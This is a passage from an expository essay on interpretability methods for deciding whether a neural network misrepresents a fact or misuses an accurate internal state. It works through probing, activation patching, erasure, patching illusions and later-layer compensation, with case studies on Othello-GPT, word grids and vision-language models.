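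Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations, whereas earlier work on Othello did. Li and colleagues made the original edits, and Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports that simple edits along a linear probe's directions made the network choose almost only moves that were legal on the edited board. Balogh and Jelasity cite Adam Karvonen's work on chess as a source of the idea that a decoded board affects a model's moves.

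If changing one direction in the activations changes every rule that depends on B4, those rules share an input, even though a sceptic could call such an edit just a convenient way to change many heuristics at once. That input can misrepresent B4, and a rule can also produce the wrong output from an accurate input. The distinction between misrepresentation and faulty use therefore still makes sense if the network runs on heuristics, at least for synthetic Othello-GPT.

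If a network runs on many heuristics, the question of misrepresentation or misuse applies to individual squares rather than the whole board. Different rules maintain the states of different squares, and separate rules read those states, so the network can make different errors on different squares. After White plays A4, for example, it might misrepresent C4 as white when the square is black. It might also represent B4 correctly but misuse that state because another rule misreads it.

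## Which interventions separate a wrong state from a faulty use

If a network plays an illegal move at A4, researchers can't tell from the move alone whether the network represented B4 as the wrong colour or represented it correctly and misused that information. To find out more, they can decode the network's state for B4, change that state, change whatever competes with it, and see how the network's scores change. They need several of these tests because each result fits more than one kind of error.

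### A worked example

Suppose again that A4 is illegal because B4 holds a black disc, and that a very simple network either rejects A4 or plays it. The true fact is *x* = +1, meaning that B4 is black (−1 would mean white). The network's internal state for the square is *s*, which should equal *x*. The network also responds to a misleading cue, the move number. A4 is usually legal at this stage of a game, so the cue is *c* = −1. The later layers combine the two into a score,

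*m* = *a*·*s* + *b*·*c*,

where *a* and *b* are the weights on the state and the cue. The network rejects A4 if *m* is positive and plays it if *m* is negative. All five networks in this table wrongly play A4.

| Fault | *s* | *a* | *b* | *m* unedited | *m* with *s* set to +1 | *m* with *s* set to −1 | *m* without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
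| Outweighed state | +1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Unread state | +1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Misread state | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong state and outweighing cue | −1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

A researcher would first decode *s* with a probe. This has to be done on the cases where the network fails, because a probe that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong in exactly those cases. *Legible Failures* (2026) does this with prompts that assign a random obligation to each of several entities. When the models named the wrong obligation, a linear probe still beat the paper's baseline by about 20 percentage points. In the table, a probe would find a wrong state in the first and last networks and a correct one in the other three.

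Next, the researcher replaces the state with the correct one. This corrects the answer in the case of misrepresentation, where *m* rises from −3 to +1. In the last network, *m* rises only from −3 to −1, so the network still plays A4. A researcher who recorded only the moves would wrongly conclude that the state made no difference.

Replacing the state with a false one distinguishes the three networks whose state was correct. The score falls if the state was outweighed, stays the same if it was unread, and rises to +1 if it was misread. The difference between the scores at *s* = +1 and *s* = −1 is 2*a*, so the two replacements together measure how strongly the later layers respond to the state and in which direction.

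Setting the cue *c* to 0 corrects the answer if the cue had outweighed a correct state. If the network did not read the state, the score becomes 0, because nothing is left to determine the answer. The last network needs both repairs, since either one alone gives a score of −1 and the two together give +1.

The remaining test is to trace which components read the state. The weight *a* is the sum of their individual weights, so it can be zero when two components cancel out. Suppose an attention head responds to *s* with a weight of +1 and an MLP with a weight of −1. Changing *s* for both leaves the score at −2, so the state appears unused. But if the researcher sets *s* to −1 only in the input to the attention head, the score drops to −4.

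### Why a successful edit can mislead

In the outweighed case, setting *s* to +3 also corrects the answer, since 3 − 2 = +1. The state was already correct, and the edit only increased its magnitude. Researchers often steer networks this way, by adding a multiple of some direction to the activations. So when steering corrects an answer, that doesn't prove the original state was wrong.

*Legible Failures* describes pushing a model's activations away from the answer the model gave and towards the answer a probe decoded. This raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. Whenever it corrected an answer, the probe had already decoded the right value, so the correction can't be evidence of a misrepresentation.

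The natural safeguard is to set variables only to values that the network reaches by itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would take on a different input. In the example, *s* takes only the values +1 and −1. If edits are limited to these values, none corrects the network whose state was outweighed, but setting *s* to +1 still corrects the one that misrepresented B4.

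### Patching and the restoration score

Researchers usually make such a replacement by activation patching, copying activations from a run where the network does well into the failed run. The restoration score that Datta and colleagues used for letter counting is the rise in *m* as a share of the gap between the two runs' scores.

Suppose the good run comes from a position where B4 is black, the state is correct, and the move number also favours rejecting A4, so that *c* = +1. In the misrepresentation case, *m* is +3 in the good run and −3 in the failed one. Copying the state from the good run into the failed one raises *m* to +1, which restores 4/6, or about 0.67, of the difference. Copying the cue instead raises *m* to −1, which restores about 0.33. In the outweighed case, the state was already right, so copying it restores nothing, while copying the cue restores the whole difference.

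For the last network in the table, the result depends on the choice of good run. Removing the misleading cue gives −1. Replacing it with the helpful cue from a good run is a stronger edit and gives −1 + 2 = +1, which rescues the answer even though the state is still wrong.

For the misread state, the score is undefined because it divides by the difference between the two runs, and that network gives −1 in both. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts whose scores differed by more than 0.5. This filter is sensible for a ratio, but it removes cases that a network always gets wrong because it misreads a correct state.

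### Erasure by projection

Instead of replacing a state, a researcher can erase it. The usual method treats the activations *h* as a point in a space with many dimensions. A probe identifies the few directions *W* that carry the fact. The researcher then replaces the activations with

*h* − Π<sub>*W*</sub>(*h* − *h̄*),

where *h̄* is the average activation and Π<sub>*W*</sub> keeps only the part of a vector that lies along *W*. Along those directions, every input now has the average value, while everything at right angles to them stays as it was.

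If black and white are equally common on B4, erasure sets *s* to 0. The score rises from −3 to −1 if the state was wrong, falls from −1 to −2 if it was correct but outweighed, and stays the same if the network didn't read the state. Erasure can therefore show whether a state affected the score, and in which direction, but it can't show that the right state would have produced the right answer, because it never supplies the right state.

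Removing any part of the activations may do damage, so an erasure experiment needs a control. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) erase a model's representation of a small graph and compare the damage with that from erasing the same number of random directions. They point out that this controls only for removing arbitrary directions. Removing other information that the task needs might hurt performance just as much.

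*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) offers a stricter control for switching off a whole block of a vision model. The control edit has the same size and position as the real one but no relation to what the block computed. Erasing random directions may change very little if they barely vary between inputs, and matching the edit's size avoids this problem.

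### Edits outside the normal range

Even copying a value from a real run can produce a state that no input would produce, if the other activations are left unchanged. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that consist of two numbers and fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found states outside the natural range after three common kinds of intervention on real models.

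This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a part of the network that is otherwise silent. Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how. Each input is a list of four numbers, and the network answers "A" if any of three units fires. One unit computes

first + second − third − fourth

and fires if the result is above zero. For the inputs in class A the result is always 0, and for those in class B it is −1 or −2, so the unit never fires.

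A researcher tries to turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and it fires. The network answers "A", but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising real A's. In a diagnosis, it would look as if correcting the state had fixed the answer. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited state back into the range of real A's, the effect disappeared.

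Researchers can't reliably spot such cases by measuring how unusual the edited state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched state if it lies more than two standard deviations from normal ones. If the patch also has a large effect, the library labels it as probably spurious, even though a genuine cause also has a large effect.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested measures of this kind against known answers. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which successful edits depended on them.

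They then tested how well each measure ranked those edits above the genuine successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest normal states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the edits that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the answer. The type of distance *reward-lens* uses did better on some tasks and models but worse than chance on others.

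The paper's own test reruns the model after an edit while holding each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If much of the edit's score disappears, the edit depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their range. It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the activity towards that of similar ordinary runs helped on some tasks, but no version was reliable on all of them.

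In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring about ordinary patching, but checking for out-of-range neurons detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

### Patching illusions

The risk is greater when researchers search for the direction to edit. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit along a chosen direction can succeed through a dormant pathway, even if the network does not use the information the direction seems to carry.

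The unread state from the table can illustrate this. Suppose the activations also contain a number *q* that is 0 on every input, but that the later layers would respond to if it changed. The score is then

*m* = 0·*s* + *q* + 2*c*.

Replacing *s* alone with −1 leaves the score at −2, which correctly shows that the state is unread. But suppose a researcher edits along the diagonal, changing *s* and *q* by equal amounts until their sum matches its value in a run where B4 is white. The sum has to go from +1 to −1, so the edit lowers *s* from +1 to 0 and *q* from 0 to −1. The score falls to −3 entirely because *q* changed, but the researcher attributes the fall to the false state and wrongly concludes that the network was using a correct state that the cue outweighed.

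The diagonal looks like a good choice because the probe works along it. Since *q* is always 0, the sum *s* + *q* perfectly predicts the colour of B4.

Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov's examples did not show that such illusions are common in practice. Experiments by Liu and Chen give some support to both sides. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction to swap between runs by rewarding swaps that produce the expected answer. When they ran the search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search for a direction that works will evidently use a dormant pathway if one is easy to reach.

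They also ran the search on unmodified models after excluding the direction it had found before and the main directions of variation. With one to four of the main directions excluded, the search still often succeeded in Pythia-6.9B, and none of the successes they checked relied on neuron activity outside its normal range. As Wu and colleagues would expect, the genuine information was probably spread over more directions than the researchers had excluded, so the search could succeed without an illusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task did rely on activity outside the normal range, but without a planted pathway nobody can confirm that the mechanism was a false one.

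As a remedy, Liu and Chen added a penalty when the search produced unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and the edits still worked almost 90% of the time. The penalty helped much less when the search could not reach the genuine direction. In that case, with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, the search succeeded less often on the "he" or "she" task, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still false. A researcher therefore also needs independent reasons to believe that the search can reach the genuine direction.

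### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed a layer from a language model, later layers partly compensated for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. It can make a state that the network normally uses look unused, because removing the state does less harm than expected.

Nobody has settled why this happens. Rushing and Nanda later concluded that the repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of it occurs because some later units always counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this counteraction, so the output recovers a little without the units reacting to the damage.

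To test this, they studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons on a scale they call the dose. At +1 the neuron has its normal value for the statement. At −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it lies halfway between the two. They found that the contribution of a later unit was close to a straight line,

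contribution = baseline + *γ* × dose.

A unit with a negative slope *γ* opposes the signal. If its baseline is 0 and *γ* is −2, it contributes −2 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is removed (dose 0). A researcher who looked only after removing the signal might think the unit was compensating for the loss. Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, usually to within about 9% of the unit's range. But the units were chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for other units or tasks.

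The dose scale also shows why the common practice of setting a neuron to zero can fail to remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. For the true statement, 5 is a dose of +1, 4 is a dose of 0, and 3 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, an extreme version of the signal for "false". For the false statement, the signs are reversed, so zero gives a dose of +4 and makes the neuron's signal four times as strong.

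Zeroing a component is therefore a poor way to remove a competing signal. Setting it to the midpoint between its values on matching inputs is safer, and testing several values in that range is better still. Results that fall on a straight line suggest a constant relationship, while a sudden jump would suggest that a backup has switched on.

Compensation can also begin in the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open-weight models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Strengthening a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and when they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network.

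The next layer cancelled almost all of any extra activation along some directions, but increased it by about half along others. An edit to *s* along a cancelled direction would vanish before most of the network could respond to it, so *s* would appear unused even if the network uses it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation could explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, up to ten times a feature's highest normal value, but they didn't test this.

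A simple precaution is to decode the state again a few layers after the edit. If the old value has returned, the test has failed and provides no evidence about use. Li and colleagues dealt with a related problem in Othello-GPT by repeating their edit at later layers.

### Copies of the state

An edit may also fail because the network stores the same fact in more than one place. Suppose the network misrepresents B4 in two copies, each with a weight of 1, and the cue also has a weight of 1. The score is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, as in the first row of the table. If a researcher corrects one copy, the score rises to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the network still plays A4. The last row shows the same result for a wrong state combined with an outweighing cue, so a researcher could mistake an incomplete repair for a second fault.

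Ahmad and colleagues found signs of such sharing in the models where two neurons carried the verdict. Slightly weakening both neurons at once changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. They attribute the difference to the part of the signal that the other neuron still carried when only one was weakened.

The best available control is to train a new probe after each edit. If the new probe still recovers the fact, a copy remains, and the researcher edits that one too. Matsutani and colleagues do this for erasure because their probes identify only two or four directions in activations with at least 2,560 dimensions, and later layers could restore the information from the rest. They report results after 20 rounds, which removes up to 40 dimensions for a probe with two directions. Their comparison with random directions erased in the same way is therefore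 important.

### Probes that find something else

All of these tests depend on decoding the right state. A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, or by finding something that only correlates with the fact.

A standard check for the first problem is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If that probe does almost as well as the original, the original's success is only weak evidence about the network. Datta and colleagues skipped this check because they had kept their training and test words separate. But a probe can pass both checks while detecting a correlate instead of its target. For example, a probe meant to find the number of apples in a list could be detecting the list's length.

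To rule out a correlate, researchers need inputs where the correlate and the fact differ. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) comes close to this with probes that detect mistakes such as a wrong unit or a number that is off by one. To check that the probes weren't just learning the surface signs of each type of mistake, the study left one type out of training and tested the probe on it. Detection stayed above 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. The paper claims only that the information can be decoded, since it doesn't test whether the models use it.

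A probe can also fail when the state is correct. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that the way a model has to express a judgment can disrupt the readout from its last hidden state, even when the judgment is still there. The way the network encodes the information may also change between conditions. Matsutani and colleagues found that probes trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them, although a new probe could recover the same information equally well. Before calling a state wrong, a researcher should therefore train probes under the conditions in which the network fails. Those probes also need testing on failures left out of training, because a flexible probe may learn to correct a consistent error in the state.

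A related check can help identify misread states in models that have had further training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a language model's judgment as first encoding cues from the text and then reading them out as an answer. Researchers can train a probe on one version of a model and apply it to another. If the probe still works but the answers have changed, the readout is the likelier cause.

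Sometimes a probe can decode a state, but editing that state does not reliably change the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, carries a signal for whether a past gain or loss has been realised, as when an investor sells a share and locks in the result. A linear probe could decode this signal from prompts unlike those used to find it, but shifting the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the risks the model took. The paper's preferred explanation is that the information never reaches the computation that determines the choice, which would make it an unread state. But the same result could occur if the next layer reversed the edit, or if the probe's direction tracks the signal but later layers respond to a different direction.

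## Whether a decodable but unread state counts as an internal model

Suppose a researcher decodes an accurate state from a network, edits it in every reasonable way, and finds the output never changes. One side would say the network has an accurate internal model but isn't using it. The other would say it has no such model, only activations that somebody else could use to work out the facts.

An unread state seems more like an internal model if the network could easily start using it than if only a researcher's probe could ever read it. A person with a map in a closed drawer still has a map, even though it isn't guiding anyone. A tree's rings record past rainfall, and a scientist can read them, but nobody would say that the tree has a model of the weather. The difference seems to be that the person can open the drawer and use the map, while the tree has no way to use the record in its rings.

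Cummins would count the unread state as a representation, but Shea would not.

Those who count unread states as internal models need a criterion beyond decodability. The text of a prompt often contains enough information to work out everything a probe could decode, yet nobody calls the prompt an internal model. They can require a model to mirror the structure of what it represents, as a map does. The most useful test cases are therefore unread states whose geometry resembles what they represent.

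### A hidden grid of words

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues studied such a case in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), using a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. A program places 16 common words at random on a 4-by-4 grid, then wanders between neighbouring squares, writing down the word on each. A language model is given only this list of words. "Lamp" and "river" are barely related in ordinary text, so if the model's states for them become similar, it is probably because they are neighbours on the grid.

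The team also used 5-by-5 grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words. They tested four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over the word's recent appearances to get a single state *h*. They then compared these states with the grid in two ways.

The first measure, Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbouring words have similar states:

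energy = (sum of ‖*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>‖² over neighbouring pairs) / (the same sum over all pairs).

Distance correlation also covers words further apart. It is the correlation between the distance separating two words' states and the number of steps between the words on the grid.

Suppose the words "lamp", "river", "shoe" and "cloud" lie in a row and their states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The energy is then 3/20 = 0.15 and the distance correlation is 1. Swapping the states for "river" and "shoe" raises the energy to 9/20 = 0.45 and lowers the correlation to 0.4.

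As the list of words got longer, the models' states generally matched the grid better by both measures. In a few cases, the match appeared early and then decayed.

These measures don't show how the match arises. If an attention head mixed some of the previous word's state into each word's state, neighbours' states would become more similar, because neighbours often follow each other in the list. The geometry could then be a side effect of processing the text, more like the tree rings than the map.

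### Models that fail to apply the grid

To test whether the models could use the grid, Lepori and colleagues added pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares down, and then asked for the partner of a new word. The open-weight models mostly did badly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for moves of one or two squares on the 4-by-4 grid.

Even 40% accuracy may depend little on the grid. For moves of one square, a model that picked any word seen next to the given word would be right 33% of the time. For moves of two squares, the six example pairs and the new word use 13 of the 16 words, so a model that picked any of the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

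The models could often work out the rule when they had the grid in a convenient form. When the prompt listed each word with its coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. This suggests that their lower accuracy without the coordinates wasn't simply due to an inability to work out the rule.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if it doesn't. An inert representation is thus an unread state. They conclude that the models' representations of the grid are largely inert. They also argue that inert representations do not make up a world model, siding with those who hold that a state must be used to count as an internal model.

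However, they never edited the activations, so they did not directly test whether the state plays a causal role. Another of their results suggests that the state itself is part of the problem. The energy was higher for words in the example pairs than for the same words in the original list, which means the model's states reflected the grid less faithfully where the model had to find the rule.

In a simpler test, the models had to give the next word of the walk. They usually gave a valid neighbour when they continued the list directly, but often failed when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Yet their states matched the grid about equally well in both conditions.

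A model can continue the list without any grid by copying a word that followed the current one earlier. So although the result looks like an accurate state that becomes unread after a short delay, the delay may have disrupted only the copying, and the grid may have been unread in both conditions.

### Reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning might use the grid by describing it there. Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to four leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

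The two Gemini models scored near 100% when the prompt gave the coordinates. In a separate test, they usually identified a list of words as coming from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, but an answer counted as correct if it mentioned the right kind of grid, even if it put every word in the wrong place. Giving the models the grid's size and the kind of rule improved their accuracy on the main task, though not to 100%.

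These results suggest that the models had trouble reconstructing the grid, or reconstructing it in a form they could use. Because the models are closed, the results don't show whether the state was missing or present but unread. Limiting written reasoning usually hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but removing it sometimes made Flash much more accurate. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal states and did better than when it used its own faulty written reasoning.

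### Worked examples from other grids

If an unread state is an internal model that the network could use but doesn't, a modest change should get the network to use it. Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt. Each contained a list of words from a different grid, pairs that illustrated a move of two squares, and a question with its answer. The final question stayed the same, and none of the examples revealed where the words in that question were on the grid.

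Worked examples raised accuracy in all three of the study's main Qwen3 models on each of five kinds of graph, even when the examples came from graphs of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used at most three examples, all with the same words in the same places.

Meanwhile, the grid did not become easier to decode. The team trained linear probes to tell which words were neighbours. A probe's score was how often it placed a pair of neighbours closer together than a pair of non-neighbours, so guessing would give 0.5. In a middle layer of the smallest model, the score on the 4-by-4 grid was 0.78 without worked examples and 0.76 with 16.

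The model therefore seems to have had the same information about the grid all along. But a score of 0.78 means the map was rough, with many words out of place, so the model may have given some wrong answers by correctly using an inaccurate map. The lists were also short, at 48 to 80 words.

Much of the improvement also didn't depend on the grid. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words in the final list, which destroyed the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well. They had apparently learned from the worked examples to choose a word that was not in the pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because when they chose one of the three remaining words, they were right more often than the one in three expected by chance.

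Newer closed models showed better evidence of using the grid itself. With written reasoning switched off or kept short, they did clearly worse on shuffled lists, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 worked examples. But only its developers can check whether it has an internal map like the one in the Qwen models.

### What erasing the grid does

The erasure experiment by Matsutani and colleagues provides the causal test that the earlier study lacked. The table shows the average drop in the log probability of the right answer on the 4-by-4 grid. A drop of 0.1 means the answer became about 10% less likely.

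| Model | Grid erased, no worked examples | Random directions erased, no worked examples | Grid erased, 16 worked examples | Random directions erased, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Without worked examples, erasing the grid usually did less harm than erasing random directions, as we would expect if the model wasn't reading the grid. With 16 worked examples, erasing the grid became more harmful relative to erasing random directions in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and 12 of these changes were statistically significant. Erasing the grid did more harm than erasing random directions in 9 of the 15 combinations, compared with 1 without worked examples.

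But in the two smaller models, the shift came mainly from the control, which erased random directions. In Qwen3-4B, erasing the grid did about as much harm with worked examples as without them, while erasing random directions did much less harm with them than without. The worked examples may have made the model more robust to damage in general but still dependent on the grid, among other things. In Qwen3-14B, by contrast, erasing the grid did more harm with worked examples on every graph, though only slightly more on this one.

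The erasure was also far from complete. After 20 rounds, a new probe on the middle layer of Qwen3-4B still scored 0.70 without worked examples and 0.68 with them. Later layers could have used the information that remained, so the small effect of erasing the grid doesn't establish that the model made no use of it.

### A readable map or a new one

The worked examples may have helped the model read a map it already had or caused it to build a new one. Matsutani and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the map moves to a part of activation space where the model can read it more easily.

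The map's layout seems to be the same, because the relative distances between words barely changed. But the map's position shifted with more worked examples, as the average state moved in a direction nearly at right angles to the plane that carries the grid. This shift alone would not make the map easier or harder to read, because it leaves each word's place within the plane almost unchanged. The direction of the shift is also not very surprising, since most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

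A stronger sign of change is that the plane itself tilted. The team measured the overlap between the planes that probes found with different numbers of worked examples, where 1 means the same plane and 0 means planes at right angles. In Qwen3-4B, the overlap between the planes for 0 and 16 examples was 0.75 in layer 4, 0.34 in layer 20 and 0.19 in layer 36, the last layer. The overlap between the planes for 16 and 32 examples was at least 0.83 in all three layers, so the low values are not just noise from training separate probes.

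But with worked examples, the model also represented the grid more faithfully in a second place, at the words in the pairs that illustrate the rule. Lepori and colleagues had found the representation degraded there. The last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, also attended relatively more to the original list. This looks like a better copy of the map at the positions where it is needed, in addition to any change in how later layers read the original.

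A network computes new activations for each prompt, so no single state went from unread to read. Copying the states for the final list from a run without worked examples into a run with 16 could test the two accounts. If the copying didn't reduce accuracy, the later layers could read the old map once the worked examples had prepared them. If it did, the map had to change before the later layers could read it.

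The two sides would describe even a clear result differently. Matsutani and colleagues count a decodable state as a world model only if it contributes to the network's predictions. By this definition, a prompt about other grids can give a network a world model of one grid, even though the layout of its map of that grid hasn't changed. Those who count unread states as models would more naturally say that the network already had the map and learned to use it.

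The result gives some support to the view that the grid is stored information the model can use, even if it usually doesn't, rather than a trace that only an outside observer can read. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the model was already able to make whatever use it made of the grid.

### Counting legs in edited photographs

Similar disputes arise about models that answer questions about images. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The question for both is how many legs the animal has. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but for only 6 of the edited ones, usually because it gave the familiar number.

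The team trained a nonlinear probe at each layer to predict the true number from the model's state at the end of the prompt. When the 3-billion-parameter model wrongly gave the familiar number, the probe for at least one middle layer assigned the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases, compared with 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter version. These figures may be somewhat too high, since checking many layers increases the chance that one probe will favor the true number. In the remaining cases, the model may never have represented the extra leg clearly.

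Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the state in the 3-billion-parameter model affected the answer. They ran the model on an ordinary picture and replaced its state at the end of the prompt, at one layer, with the state from the edited picture. This had little effect in the middle layers. The shift towards the edited number was only 0.067 before layer 27, but it was 0.223 after that layer and 0.301 at the end of the network. The shift is measured as a change in the difference between the two numbers' scores, so even the full shift raises the odds of the edited number over the familiar one by only about 35%.

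The middle-layer result is good evidence of a state that a probe can decode but the network barely reads. However, nearly all of the jump at layer 27 came from its attention step. The team replaced the state only at the end of the prompt, so attention could still bring in information about the ordinary picture from other positions. The model may therefore have used information that arrived later from the image instead of an early copy of the number at the end of the prompt. In that case, the early copy was unread, but the network as a whole did read the information.

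This experiment was also narrower than the probing. The team ran it only on the 3-billion-parameter model, where it shifted the model's answers for ordinary pictures but did not correct any failures on edited ones. In two other models, a change in the decoded number likewise began to predict a change in the output only in later layers, but the team did not test for causation in those models.

Further training can make the model answer from the edited pictures. Fine-tuning on such pairs raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the examples analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. Putting only the fine-tuned middle layers into the original network gave 24.3%, and adding the late layers gave most of the remaining gain. This would be consistent with the late layers learning to read a state that was already accurate. But the middle layers changed too, and some of the gain may come from memorisation,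 since the training pictures came from the same dataset as the examples analysed.

### Answers that survive a blurred image

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a benchmark about which objects are in a picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were right 93.3% of the time.

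If an answer stays the same when the picture is blurred, it did not depend on the lost detail. The model may or may not have represented that detail when the picture was sharp, so the test measures use but cannot detect an unread state. The unchanged answers are highly accurate partly because of selection, since answers that the model can get right from the question or the general scene are the most likely to stay the same.

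The claim that a network has an internal model it doesn't use therefore rests on the internal evidence. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Hidden in Plain Sight* by Fu and colleagues (2025), as evidence that models can preserve visual details that don't guide their answers.

### Facts that return when the question names the subject

Some questions about a picture require a fact that isn't visible in it, such as the birth year of the actor shown. The model must recognise the actor and then recall the year. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions to find out where four open-weight models went wrong.

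The team first asked each model whether the picture showed a named person or thing, once with the right name and once with each of three wrong names. A model passed if it said yes to the right name and no to the others. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, the team asked that question again with the name included, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?" The table shows the range across the four models, as a share of all questions.

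| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Recognised it, and was right only with the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |

Only the last row suggests that the model had the information it needed but failed to use it. In these datasets, this failure was much less common than apparently lacking the fact. The team had removed questions that any of the models could answer without the picture, so the shares may differ for other questions.

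Vo and colleagues present these labels as practical categories, not as proof of what caused each error. For example, a model might pass the recognition test with only a vague representation of an insect, and the name in the second question might then supply missing information. The model would have misrepresented the insect, but the test would record a failure to recall a fact.

Even when the fact returns, it may not have been present as an internal state during the failed run, because a network's weights can store a fact that never appears in its activations for a particular prompt. Earlier studies that Vo and colleagues discuss concluded that these models often form a state for the subject only after the layers that would have retrieved the fact. That state is accurate, but those layers cannot use it, and a state for the answer may never form.

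Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether naming the subject would help. The best probe averaged 53.5, compared with 49.8 for guessing. The activations they examined therefore gave little sign of whether the model could recall the fact with help or lacked it altogether. A probe for the fact itself might do better, but these results don't show that the network contained an accurate answer.

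### A picture that never forms

A model can also have all the information it needs without forming the relevant state. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each the drawing contained. The programs listed the coordinates of every line in a random order. A person could draw the lines and count the shapes by looking, but without a drawing would have to work out from the list which lines belonged together.

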